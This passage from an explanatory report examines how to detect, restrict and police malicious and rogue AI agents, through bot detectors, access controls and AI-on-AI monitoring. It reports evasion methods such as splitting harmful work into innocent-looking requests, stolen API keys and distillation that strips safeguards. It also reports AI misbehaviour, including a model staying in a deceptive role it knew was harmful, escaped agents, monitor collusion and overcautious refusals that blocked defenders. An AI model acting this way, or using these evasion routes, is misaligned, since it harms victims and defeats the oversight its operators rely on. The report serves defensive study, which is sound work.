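The most effective detectors collect the most data about people. A site can use a browser fingerprint to track someone across visits without a cookie, even after they clear their browsing data, and a behavioural detector records the rhythm of their typing. A site can limit the data to security uses and delete it quickly, but visitors can't easily check whether it does. Proof-of-work's main advantage is that it needs no personal data, but it didn't stop the AI agents. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that future defences may rely on tokens backed by a device's hardware, such as Private Access Tokens, which are designed to verify a device without identifying its owner. These tokens could shut out people with old or uncommon devices, and an agent running on its user's own laptop might still qualify for one.

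Detectors may be more likely to mistake disabled people for bots. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may never move the mouse. Dictation software can fill a whole field at once, much as several of the agents did. Picture puzzles exclude blind people unless the site offers an alternative, and invisible checks judge behaviour instead, which may count against the same people. An average error rate can hide this. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of most users but 30 percent of a group that makes up one user in a hundred, its overall false positive rate is only 1.3 percent. We can't tell from the students Wang and colleagues recruited how large the difference is. Sites can reduce the harm by testing detectors with disabled users and offering another way in, such as a code sent by email. Some people who can't easily use a mouse may also come to depend on AI agents, so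 blocking all agents would shut them out too.

Many harmless bots are run by volunteers who archive web pages, researchers who collect data, and charities that check whether sites are accessible. A list of approved bots favours Google and OpenAI over them, because site owners have heard of the big companies. Signatures would help if anyone could obtain a key cheaply and sites judged unknown signers by their conduct. If sites accept only signers that a few security companies have approved, those companies will in effect decide who may run a bot on much of the web.

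## Limiting access: identity checks, account bans and restricted models

A website can detect a bot only after someone has built it and sent it out. AI developers and cloud companies can act earlier, because a criminal who wants an AI agent to break into companies needs things that other people control, including an account, a model that is good at hacking, answers to harmful requests, rented computers, and usually some stolen passwords and a way to pay. Access control means refusing at least one of these. The developers' own reports suggest that it can keep attackers away from the best-guarded models for a while but rarely keeps a determined group away from AI altogether.

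### Opening an account

Banks have to check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer", and AI developers have begun to do the same. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic started asking some users for government-issued identity documents in April 2026. The user photographs the original document and takes a selfie, and the contractor Persona holds both. Anthropic refuses photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences. People who fail can try again with better lighting or another document, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

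Anthropic asks only some users to verify their identity. It can require a check when its systems detect signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country the company doesn't serve, such as Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail.

An identity check can show that a real person presented a real document, but not who uses the account afterward. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked victims into completing a genuine identity check at another online service, then took over the session they had just verified. Stealing an account that has already passed the check is even simpler. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes malware that copies logged-in sessions from infected computers, so the thief doesn't need to log in.

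Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret string that takes the place of a password. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys, then spread requests across several keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Stricter checks on new accounts would not have helped, because the stolen keys belonged to other people's existing accounts.

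### Getting a model that can hack

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began limiting access to their models' hacking capabilities separately from ordinary access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's change as a move from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives members an ordinary model without its usual safety filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for hacking work. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements.

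OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of a test that used advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack.

| Model | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
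| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals on this test. A thief who stole a Blue account would get little extra help with these requests. A stolen Red account would be far more useful, which is presumably one reason OpenAI decided to require individual members to log in with a physical security key from September 1.

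Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. It has had three levels of access since October 2026 and is open only to paying customers, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* (2026). Independent researchers can get only the level called Defense. Under an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic blocked some requests, such as help with writing ransomware, even for approved users, because such requests have almost no legitimate purpose.

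The strictest way to limit access is to withhold a model's abilities from nearly everyone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities at first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

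There is some evidence that these limits work. Anthropic reports that only one of the misuse cases it published in September 2026 involved Mythos or Fable, its best-guarded models. That case involved copying a model's abilities, not hacking. But both models were new for much of the period, so attackers had little time to try them.

Limiting access to one model may just move people to the next best. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by training its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Its attempts went badly, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A limit still helps if the next best model is worse at hacking, but a developer's safeguards do less good when a competitor has an equally capable model with weaker ones.

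Restricted models also attract thieves. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. But a few other people used Mythos without authorisation within weeks of its limited release.

### Sending a harmful request

A misuse classifier is a program that reads a user's conversation with a model and blocks it if it looks harmful. The developer has to decide how harmful a conversation must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but stops more honest work, and since most users are honest, the same base-rate problem arises as with detectors on websites.

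Developers also train the model itself to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a more than 99 percent chance with Sol. The real chance is probably lower, because the filters may block what the model doesn't refuse and because ten attempts are easier to notice than one. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

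A more serious weakness is that harmful work can be split into parts that look innocent. In the 2025 espionage operation, the attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies, and their software gave it small technical tasks that Anthropic thought would each look legitimate alone. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that a hacker linked to China had used a similar pretext, posing as a contestant in a hacking competition to get help from Gemini.

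Anthropic noticed the espionage because the activity went on for so long and reached several operations per second. Judging each request separately had failed to reveal it. By then the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Sometimes even a whole conversation looks harmless. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the studio told users they were talking to real people or that it charged them for messages. In a few sampled cases, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

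Developers can deal with this by connecting conversations and accounts, and OpenAI has widened its monitoring of high-risk users to do so. But developers can't connect conversations they don't store, and some business customers have a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Anthropic found that one platform used such a service to hide requests sent by virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. Honest companies want the same arrangement to protect their secrets, so abolishing it would harm them.

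More context doesn't always help either. Anthropic's classifiers let through research on venoms and toxins that could have led to painkillers or to poisons, and the company concluded that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now thinks that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. Hacking poses much the same problem, because a criminal can use a working exploit to break into a server and the server's owner can use it to check that a repair has worked.

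### Computers, payment and passwords

An agent also needs ordinary servers to scan targets and store what it steals. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate rented ten from Amazon, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. A cloud company would have trouble recognising this as the start of a crime, since researchers also download apps in bulk. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. That might help investigators trace a server to the person who rented it, but not if that person used a stolen account.

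Payment is a weak barrier for similar reasons. Resellers of AI access open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen or disposable card numbers. Someone with a stolen API key doesn't need a card, because the bill goes to the key's owner. Anthropic points out that thieves can also sell the keys they steal. Companies can limit the damage with a spending cap on each key, which would also alert them when someone else starts using it.

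The most useful limit inside a victim's network is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises invoices can have a read-only key that works for one folder and expires that evening. An attacker who hijacks the agent or steals the key gets only the invoices.

Such limits were missing in several of the 2026 break-ins. In one, an attacker who had stolen a single developer's access token gained full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an attacker planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services, and obtained the company's working keys to several developers' models, which were stored there. If the environment had held only a test key with a small budget, the attacker would have gained very little.

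Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, also works on rogue agents because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Claude could not have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip if Anthropic had let it read web pages but not submit forms. The experts ranked permission frameworks third among their priorities for AI security, and they want permissions to be "granular and governable by policy", in Gekker and colleagues' words. Operators are tempted to grant full access at the start, because otherwise someone has to decide in advance what each agent needs, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask for more access is much less appealing.

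### Identifiers for agents

People who encounter an unfamiliar agent can't tell from its permissions whose it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, carry an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. After an incident, this could help investigators find out whom to question and victims find out whom to ask to shut the agent down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, discusses binding an agent's identity to that of a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

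This goes further than signed web traffic, which shows only which company's software sent a request. A developer may have millions of users, and a website with a complaint needs to reach the right one. The developer could keep the user's name and release it only after an incident, so that shops couldn't use the identifier to track people across the web.

Like signatures, identifiers would help most with rogue agents, since criminals would omit identifiers or use stolen ones. If the hacktivist's agents had carried identifiers tied to the API keys they used, the victims would have blamed the keys' innocent owners.

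### Banned accounts and where their users went

When prevention fails, the developer bans the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day. That figure covers every kind of violation, including being under 18 or opening an account in an unsupported country, so it doesn't show how many attackers Anthropic stopped.

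Anthropic found that in most of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report, agents carried out or coordinated attacks rather than only answering questions.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | What people still did |
|---|---:|---|
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Russian espionage | More than 20 | Chose targets and adjusted the agents' instructions |
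| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 | Built the system, used its findings and took part in some break-ins |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Little during long stretches of the attack |

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gave a milder picture, describing attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. The two accounts cover different customers and different years, so they don't necessarily conflict.

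A ban stops the agent running on the account, which can matter a great deal during an attack, but it doesn't remove intruders from the victim's computers. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 spies had passed their access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. The victims still had to find the intruders and lock them out, so Anthropic's warnings to them were at least as important as the bans.

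Banned operators also tend to return through new accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and helped take down the relay network that disguised its location. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new accounts under new identities. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in the largest distillation campaign it has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts.

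Most bans cost attackers too little to deter them. If a replacement account costs $50 and the developer bans it after 1,000 attempted break-ins, the ban adds five cents to the cost of each attempt. Even a ban after every attempt would add only $50, about half the amount needed to make the campaign in the earlier worked example unprofitable. Attackers who use stolen keys don't pay even that. Bans do more good by interrupting attacks early than by making them expensive, so the speed of detection matters more than the number of accounts closed.

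Resellers make it easier to recover from a ban. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and such services replace banned accounts without any action by the customer. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban it as a whole. Buyers can't trust these sellers, however. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers. Police might exploit this distrust, as Britain's National Crime Agency tried to do with fake booters.

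An attacker can also change provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The virologists' platform automatically sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. Developers share findings about banned groups, which should help if the competitor acts on them. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance and permissions third.

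Sharing does not stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home and can retrain it to stop refusing. If Casper and Mindermann are right that the best of these models are 3 to 12 months behind the closed ones, restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities by about that long. If only Mythos could find a particular flaw in April 2026, an open-weight model might become able to find it sometime between July 2026 and April 2027. The delay is very useful, but only to companies that repair their software in the meantime. Distillation may shorten the delay, since a model trained on a closed model's answers can pick up its abilities without its safeguards.

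### Defenders who are shut out

These restrictions can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in the middle of a break-in, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. After Fable's release, one researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" set off its guardrails, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. In the same article, someone at a security start-up sided with the developer, saying it was better to block too much at first and relax the rules later.

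OpenAI makes a similar argument, but it warned before Astra's release that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some work with no obvious connection to security. It promised to adjust them.

The developers' main answer is vetted access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of members at 2,000 approved organisations. After attacks on American water systems, the company offered the affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. One security company in the programme said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not completed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but the gain is plausible because the ordinary model refuses many requests.

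Vetting helps defenders who apply before they need access. A small hospital that has just discovered an intruder in its network can't wait for approval, and a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not have an employer to vouch for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants objective criteria that admit legitimate applicants of all sizes. Whether it offers a quick emergency procedure would be a good test of that aim. Developers could temporarily help a victim analyse its own logs without also unlocking help with attacks.

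The companies that decide who counts as a defender also profit from the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue. These companies may still restrict access in good faith, but a company that blocks security work and sells permission to do it has less reason to make the free version's blocking more precise.

### The attackers nobody caught

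Providers can report only the attackers they found. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable, and it can see how people use Claude but not other models. Its statement that nobody in those cases used Mythos to break into anything does not rule out that someone did so undetected.

Which accounts get banned also affects how attackers appear to behave. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse had used AI to write malware. Requests for malware are among the easiest to recognise. Attackers who asked only for harmless-looking pieces of code were less likely to be banned, so the share among all attackers could be much lower.

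Companies have relied on outside information in some cases. Anthropic learned from the research group All Eyes on Wagner about a man in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce pro-Russian radio material every day. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts that the company linked to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the criminals had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel, which more careful criminals would not have done.

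Tips from outside could also give a rough measure of what providers miss. Suppose the police, without Anthropic's help, identify 50 attackers who used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 20 of them. That would suggest that Anthropic catches about 40 percent of attackers who use Claude. The true figure would probably be lower, because attackers careless enough for the police to find are likely to be careless with their AI accounts too.

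## Arguments for and against AI systems that police other AI systems

Account bans can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, or a developer's own agents that have escaped from a test. Many people in the industry therefore want AI systems to catch other AI systems. Executives and researchers who spoke to Bomey and Sabin said more AI was the surest solution to the security problems of 2026. Their case is strongest for a monitor that watches agents for the machines' owners. It weakens as the system gains more freedom to act, especially if it can enter other people's computers.

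### From the AI Nanny to policing agents

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an early and ambitious version of the idea. A machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots, would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people could work out how to build far more powerful machines safely. Goertzel returned to the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

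He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are increasingly unable to watch for the danger themselves. Later proposals mostly keep the last claim but drop the idea of a world ruler.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed several schemes for dividing the work of policing AI among many systems. Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Goertzel and Joel Pitt preferred a community of roughly equally intelligent AI systems that would stop any member that went wrong.

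Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the idea in a January 2024 interview with TIME as "my good AI against your bad AI". He expected smarter, well-behaved systems to take down the bad ones, much as police and armies do with people. In 2025, Campedelli suggested a narrower approach, in which "policing agents" monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crosses a preset risk threshold. He called the suggestion provocative but pointed out that security software has long stopped malicious programs faster than people could.

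By September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had announced a product based on this idea. The open-source platform would monitor agents and potentially quarantine them, and more than 100 other companies were involved.

### Four levels of police power

These proposals differ most in what they would let the police system do.

| Power | What the system does | What a mistake can cost |
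|---|---|---|
| Watch and report | Reads an agent's actions and alerts a person | Wasted staff time |
| Block an action | Refuses one command, message or payment | A failed task |
| Quarantine | Cuts the agent off from networks, keys and other agents | Everything the agent was running stops |
| Pursue | Enters other people's machines to disable or delete an agent | Damage to people who never agreed to the risk |

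When attacks are rare, even a good detection system produces mostly false alarms. Staff can tolerate these errors and still find the system useful if it only reports the agents it flags, but not if it deletes them.

A system that can only report problems depends on people to act on its reports. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue. A system that could quarantine agents might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if its designers had told it to treat agents scanning a research network as an emergency. The designers might well have made the same mistake as the staff.

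An owner can authorise an AI system to report, block and quarantine malicious bots on the owner's own machines, and can usually reverse those actions. But if the system pursues a bot onto someone else's machine, that machine's owner has not authorised the intrusion and may not know about it.

### Whether defenders' AI would win

The main argument for AI policing is that agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise, that only AI can keep pace with them, and that defenders will have the best-resourced AI.

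The volume of work is a better reason to use AI to police other AI systems than the speed of attacks. The agents inside Hugging Face carried out about five logged actions a minute, which one person could just about follow. But when Anthropic searched for further break-ins, it had about 481 million transcripts to check. At one minute each, that would take 4,000 people a year of full-time work. AI's capacity to do so much work also helps attackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI eases this shortage.

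Companies can slow their own agents by running fewer of them, limiting their permissions, or requiring approval before risky steps, but competition discourages this. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the examples of share trading, where algorithms act within fractions of a second, and missile defence, where the operator may have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They expect people to hand over more and more decisions to computers in any contest with high stakes and little time.

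The claim that only AI can keep pace is true of some policing. Recognising an intrusion in a long transcript takes something like understanding, and Hugging Face's AI model did in hours what the company expected to take days. AI can also help write the rules, since people struggle to imagine all the ways an agent might get around them. But stopping an agent often takes no intelligence. An expired key fails however fast the agent tries it, and an ordinary spam filter caught Claude's false murder tip.

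LeCun's confidence depends on the remaining step, that the good side will have the better AI. He wants developers to publish their models so that progress is as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". His interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which defenders would not have if models were open. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. The interviewer asked whether that was going well, and LeCun conceded that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

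Defenders probably have the advantage over ordinary criminals, at least while open-weight models trail closed ones and developers give their strongest models to defenders first. The advantage is much less certain against a state, and it can disappear against a rogue agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a leading developer's own models, and a monitor is unlikely to be much more capable than an agent of that kind. Monitoring could also roughly double a developer's costs if it used an equally expensive model to read everything its agents did.

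Even a large lead may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one gap and a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible ways in, and its defensive AI leaves each of them open with an independent probability of 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If the defensive AI becomes ten times better, so that each way in has a 0.01 percent chance of being left open, the company's chance of having a gap falls to about 10 percent. This improvement helps the company a great deal, but it matters less to an attacker who doesn't care whom he robs, because about ten out of 100 such companies would still have a gap.

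Once the intruder is inside, the defender has the easier task, because noticing a single step is enough. In the earlier 20-step intrusion, doubling the chance of detection at each step from 10 to 20 percent would cut the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed from 12 percent to about 1 percent. Defenders therefore gain more from superior AI inside their own networks than at the boundary, as long as a person or an automated system responds to the alarm before the data is stolen.

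### A police system with faults of its own

Sotala and Yampolskiy object that AI systems can usefully police one another only if their goals are compatible with human ones. The proposal therefore depends on first solving the problem it is meant to address. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same objection to Goertzel, saying that a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence.

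Goertzel replied that it is much easier to keep a machine to its goals if it doesn't radically rewrite itself. He also dismissed the fear that power would corrupt it, because he regards corruption by power as a trait of human psychology and not of intelligence in general. He had a weaker answer to the danger that the machine might misunderstand its goals from the start. His design includes a goal of staying open to the possibility that it has made this mistake, but he admitted that the machine could misinterpret that goal too.

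AI systems that police others are easier to justify when their powers are limited. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four reasons for believing that AI systems won't cause a catastrophe: they are incapable of it, outside controls would prevent it, they are trustworthy although capable, or credible AI advisers vouch for them. For a monitor that can only read logs and send alerts, the argument can rest on outside controls. If it is badly misaligned, it can hide an attack or raise false alarms, but it can't attack anyone itself. An AI that pursues others across the internet operates outside those controls, so people have to trust it. Clymer and colleagues think that showing advanced systems to be trustworthy will probably take fundamental research advances.

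Armstrong's chain of overseers doesn't remove the need for trust. If each link has a 95 percent chance of judging the next one correctly, a chain of five works about 77 percent of the time. Armstrong acknowledged that a link might not be able to assess a smarter mind, and that people would still have to find a trustworthy system to start the chain.

A well-meaning monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent it watches. Goertzel and Pitt's community could restrain one faulty member, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it would not help if most members had the same flaw. This is a practical concern when Anthropic uses Claude to review what Claude has done. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, a little over 5 percent do. Using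 a model from another developer should help, though developers train on much of the same text and may copy one another's models. It is safer to combine the AI monitor with a different kind of safeguard, such as a honeypot or a fixed limit on what an agent can spend.

### Collusion and the AI police force

AI systems might also cooperate with the agents they are watching. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the greatest challenge is making sure that most of the systems are safe and don't unite against people. Collusion doesn't require an agreement. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from their teammates without one, and a monitor that learned from the same shared record might come to treat the cheats as normal.

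Clymer and colleagues describe an "AI police force" that addresses this with incentives. Watchdog systems earn a reward when they report misconduct and the report is proven, and receive a penalty when a report is false. Let R be the reward, L the penalty and q the chance that a report will prove correct. A watchdog that maximises its expected reward reports when

q·R > (1 − q)·L, which means q > L / (R + L)

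If an AI monitor's reward for a correct report equals its penalty for a false one, it reports anything it rates as more likely true than not. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it reports only what it rates as more than 90 percent likely. The people who set these numbers therefore decide how many missed attacks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The rule has some gaps. A watchdog that never reports anything loses nothing, so the operators would need to plant some violations and penalise watchdogs that miss them. A watchdog that is rewarded for every proven report has a reason to tempt other agents into misconduct. Someone also has to verify the reports, and if that is another AI, it could be part of the collusion. Finally, the rule assumes that watchdogs pursue the reward. The same assumption made it doubtful that punishment could deter an AI agent, but here a developer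 can at least test it on watchdogs it has trained itself.

### Hijacking and the power of whoever runs it

A police system is an attractive target because it can see a lot and may be able to shut things down. It also has to read what its suspects write, so an attacker can plant instructions there. Security tools have already been used to break into systems, as when Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company through the company's malware scanner. The natural defence is to give the police system as few permissions as possible, but this also limits what it can do in an emergency.

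The rightful owner of a policing AI could also misuse it. Campedelli warns that policing agents could create new forms of surveillance and control that are open to abuse, and that harmful behaviour is hard to define for such opaque systems. He thinks the agents would need international oversight, and that research on accountability and proportionality in human policing could help design it. Goertzel accepted that the AI nanny he proposed would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party that installed it without asking everyone else. He compared it to government, which he finds offensive but preferable to rule by armed gangs.

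LeCun instead warns, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that keeping AI locked up for security would let a few companies control what everyone reads. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the good side will be superior. Defenders can lead only in computing power if everyone has the same models, but they concentrate power in their own hands if they keep the best models to themselves.

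Control could be less concentrated if each company ran its own monitors on its own machines, with logs that outsiders can inspect and a person who hears complaints from the owners of blocked agents. No one would then be in charge of the whole internet. But many companies would probably buy their monitors from the same few suppliers, some of which would profit whether or not the monitors made anyone safer. Chip makers could also benefit, according to a market analyst cited by Bomey and Sabin, because each security agent that runs beside a working agent adds new demand for computing.

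### Hunting a rogue AI across the internet

The American research institute RAND has examined the most extreme use of AI policing. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone if an AI had escaped human control, was spreading around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

Two of his options involve no AI. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Shutting down the internet would require control of many organisations, some of them abroad, and a capable AI might find other routes.

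The remaining option is to release AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into machines, rewrite themselves to survive there and compete with a rogue AI that was trying to remove them. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would instead look for the rogue system on infected machines and delete it.

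A hunter-killer AI has to be effective and stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. It may need to be unrestricted to beat an unrestricted opponent, but it could then become a second rogue AI. Its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. That advantage might make up for restrictions on the hunter-killer if more computing power reliably makes an AI more capable. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative and concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount.

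An AI system that polices other AI systems could disrupt the networks it is meant to protect. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a much simpler program. This worm entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a malicious worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more machines generated so much traffic that it slowed or disabled networks it was apparently meant to help. It caused this disruption even though Blaster did not fight back and Welchia could not rewrite itself.

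RAND also ran a tabletop exercise about a similar crisis, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four two-hour sessions, participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard about a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

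Participants favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as the scenario described. They wanted better ways to analyse AI models quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a plan prepared in advance. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

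This is a problem for a police AI that acts before anyone knows the cause. Hugging Face guessed wrongly about its attacker, even with time and an AI model to help. A hunter-killer that made a similar mistake on a foreign military network could start the conflict the advisers were trying to avoid.

Neither study tested a police AI. Vermeer's reasoning can expose conflicts within a plan, such as the one between control and effectiveness, but it can't establish how likely the plan is to succeed. He also deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might work better. An exercise can reveal which facts decision-makers would ask for and where they would disagree, but not whether their choices would have worked. The organisers had also decided in advance that the government would learn the true cause within a week. Smith and colleagues are postponing judgements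 about the best policy until they have run a scenario many more times. Vermeer co-wrote the exercise report, so the two studies are not independent.

### The law on entering other people's computers

A private company that sent an AI system into someone else's server to disable a malicious bot would probably break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if it meant well. Prosecutors would have an easier case against the company than against a developer whose agent entered the same server by accident, because the company would have intended the access and known it had no permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has the same effect. Members of Congress proposed a limited right to "hack back" in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill passed.

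Police have more freedom. The American statute exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement, and since 2016 a single federal judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts. In 2021 the FBI used court approval to delete attackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States, often before the owners knew about the break-in. The agents removed only files they had already identified.

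This procedure would work poorly for an AI that chose its own targets. A judge can't assess an intrusion into machines that nobody has identified yet. A self-replicating program could also spread to another country within seconds, and an American warrant gives no authority over servers there, where the same intrusion may be a crime.

Asking the hosting company to shut down a bot's server is usually simpler than breaking into it. A cloud company can suspend a customer's server under its terms of service, and can restore it if the complaint turns out to be wrong. A police AI could find the server, collect the evidence and send the request. This works only if the host responds quickly and isn't on the attacker's side, so it would do little against criminals who rent from hosts that ignore complaints, or against a state that runs its own servers.

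## Tests and field results of AI systems that detect or stop others

In tests, AI systems have been good at finding and repairing software flaws, and fairly good at recognising misbehaviour by other agents. They have been much worse at stopping agents run by strangers without also stopping harmless ones. There is little evidence from use in the field. Nvidia and Microsoft both launched systems for containing AI agents in autumn 2026, but by early December nobody outside the two companies had published measurements of how well either works.

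### Telling a hostile agent to stop

A website's owner can't switch off an agent that runs on someone else's computer, but can control what the agent reads on the site. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether a message on a page could make a malicious agent give up. They posted their benchmark, KILLBENCH, in November 2025 and later added models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, which are no longer the strongest available.

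The agents worked on seven test websites and received 550 harmful instructions, such as collecting people's contact details or scanning a site for weaknesses. Each instruction used wording meant to get past the model's usual refusals. A message appeared on the second page the agent opened, and the researchers recorded whether it stopped there. Since some agents refused the task before they saw the message, the main measure leaves those runs out:

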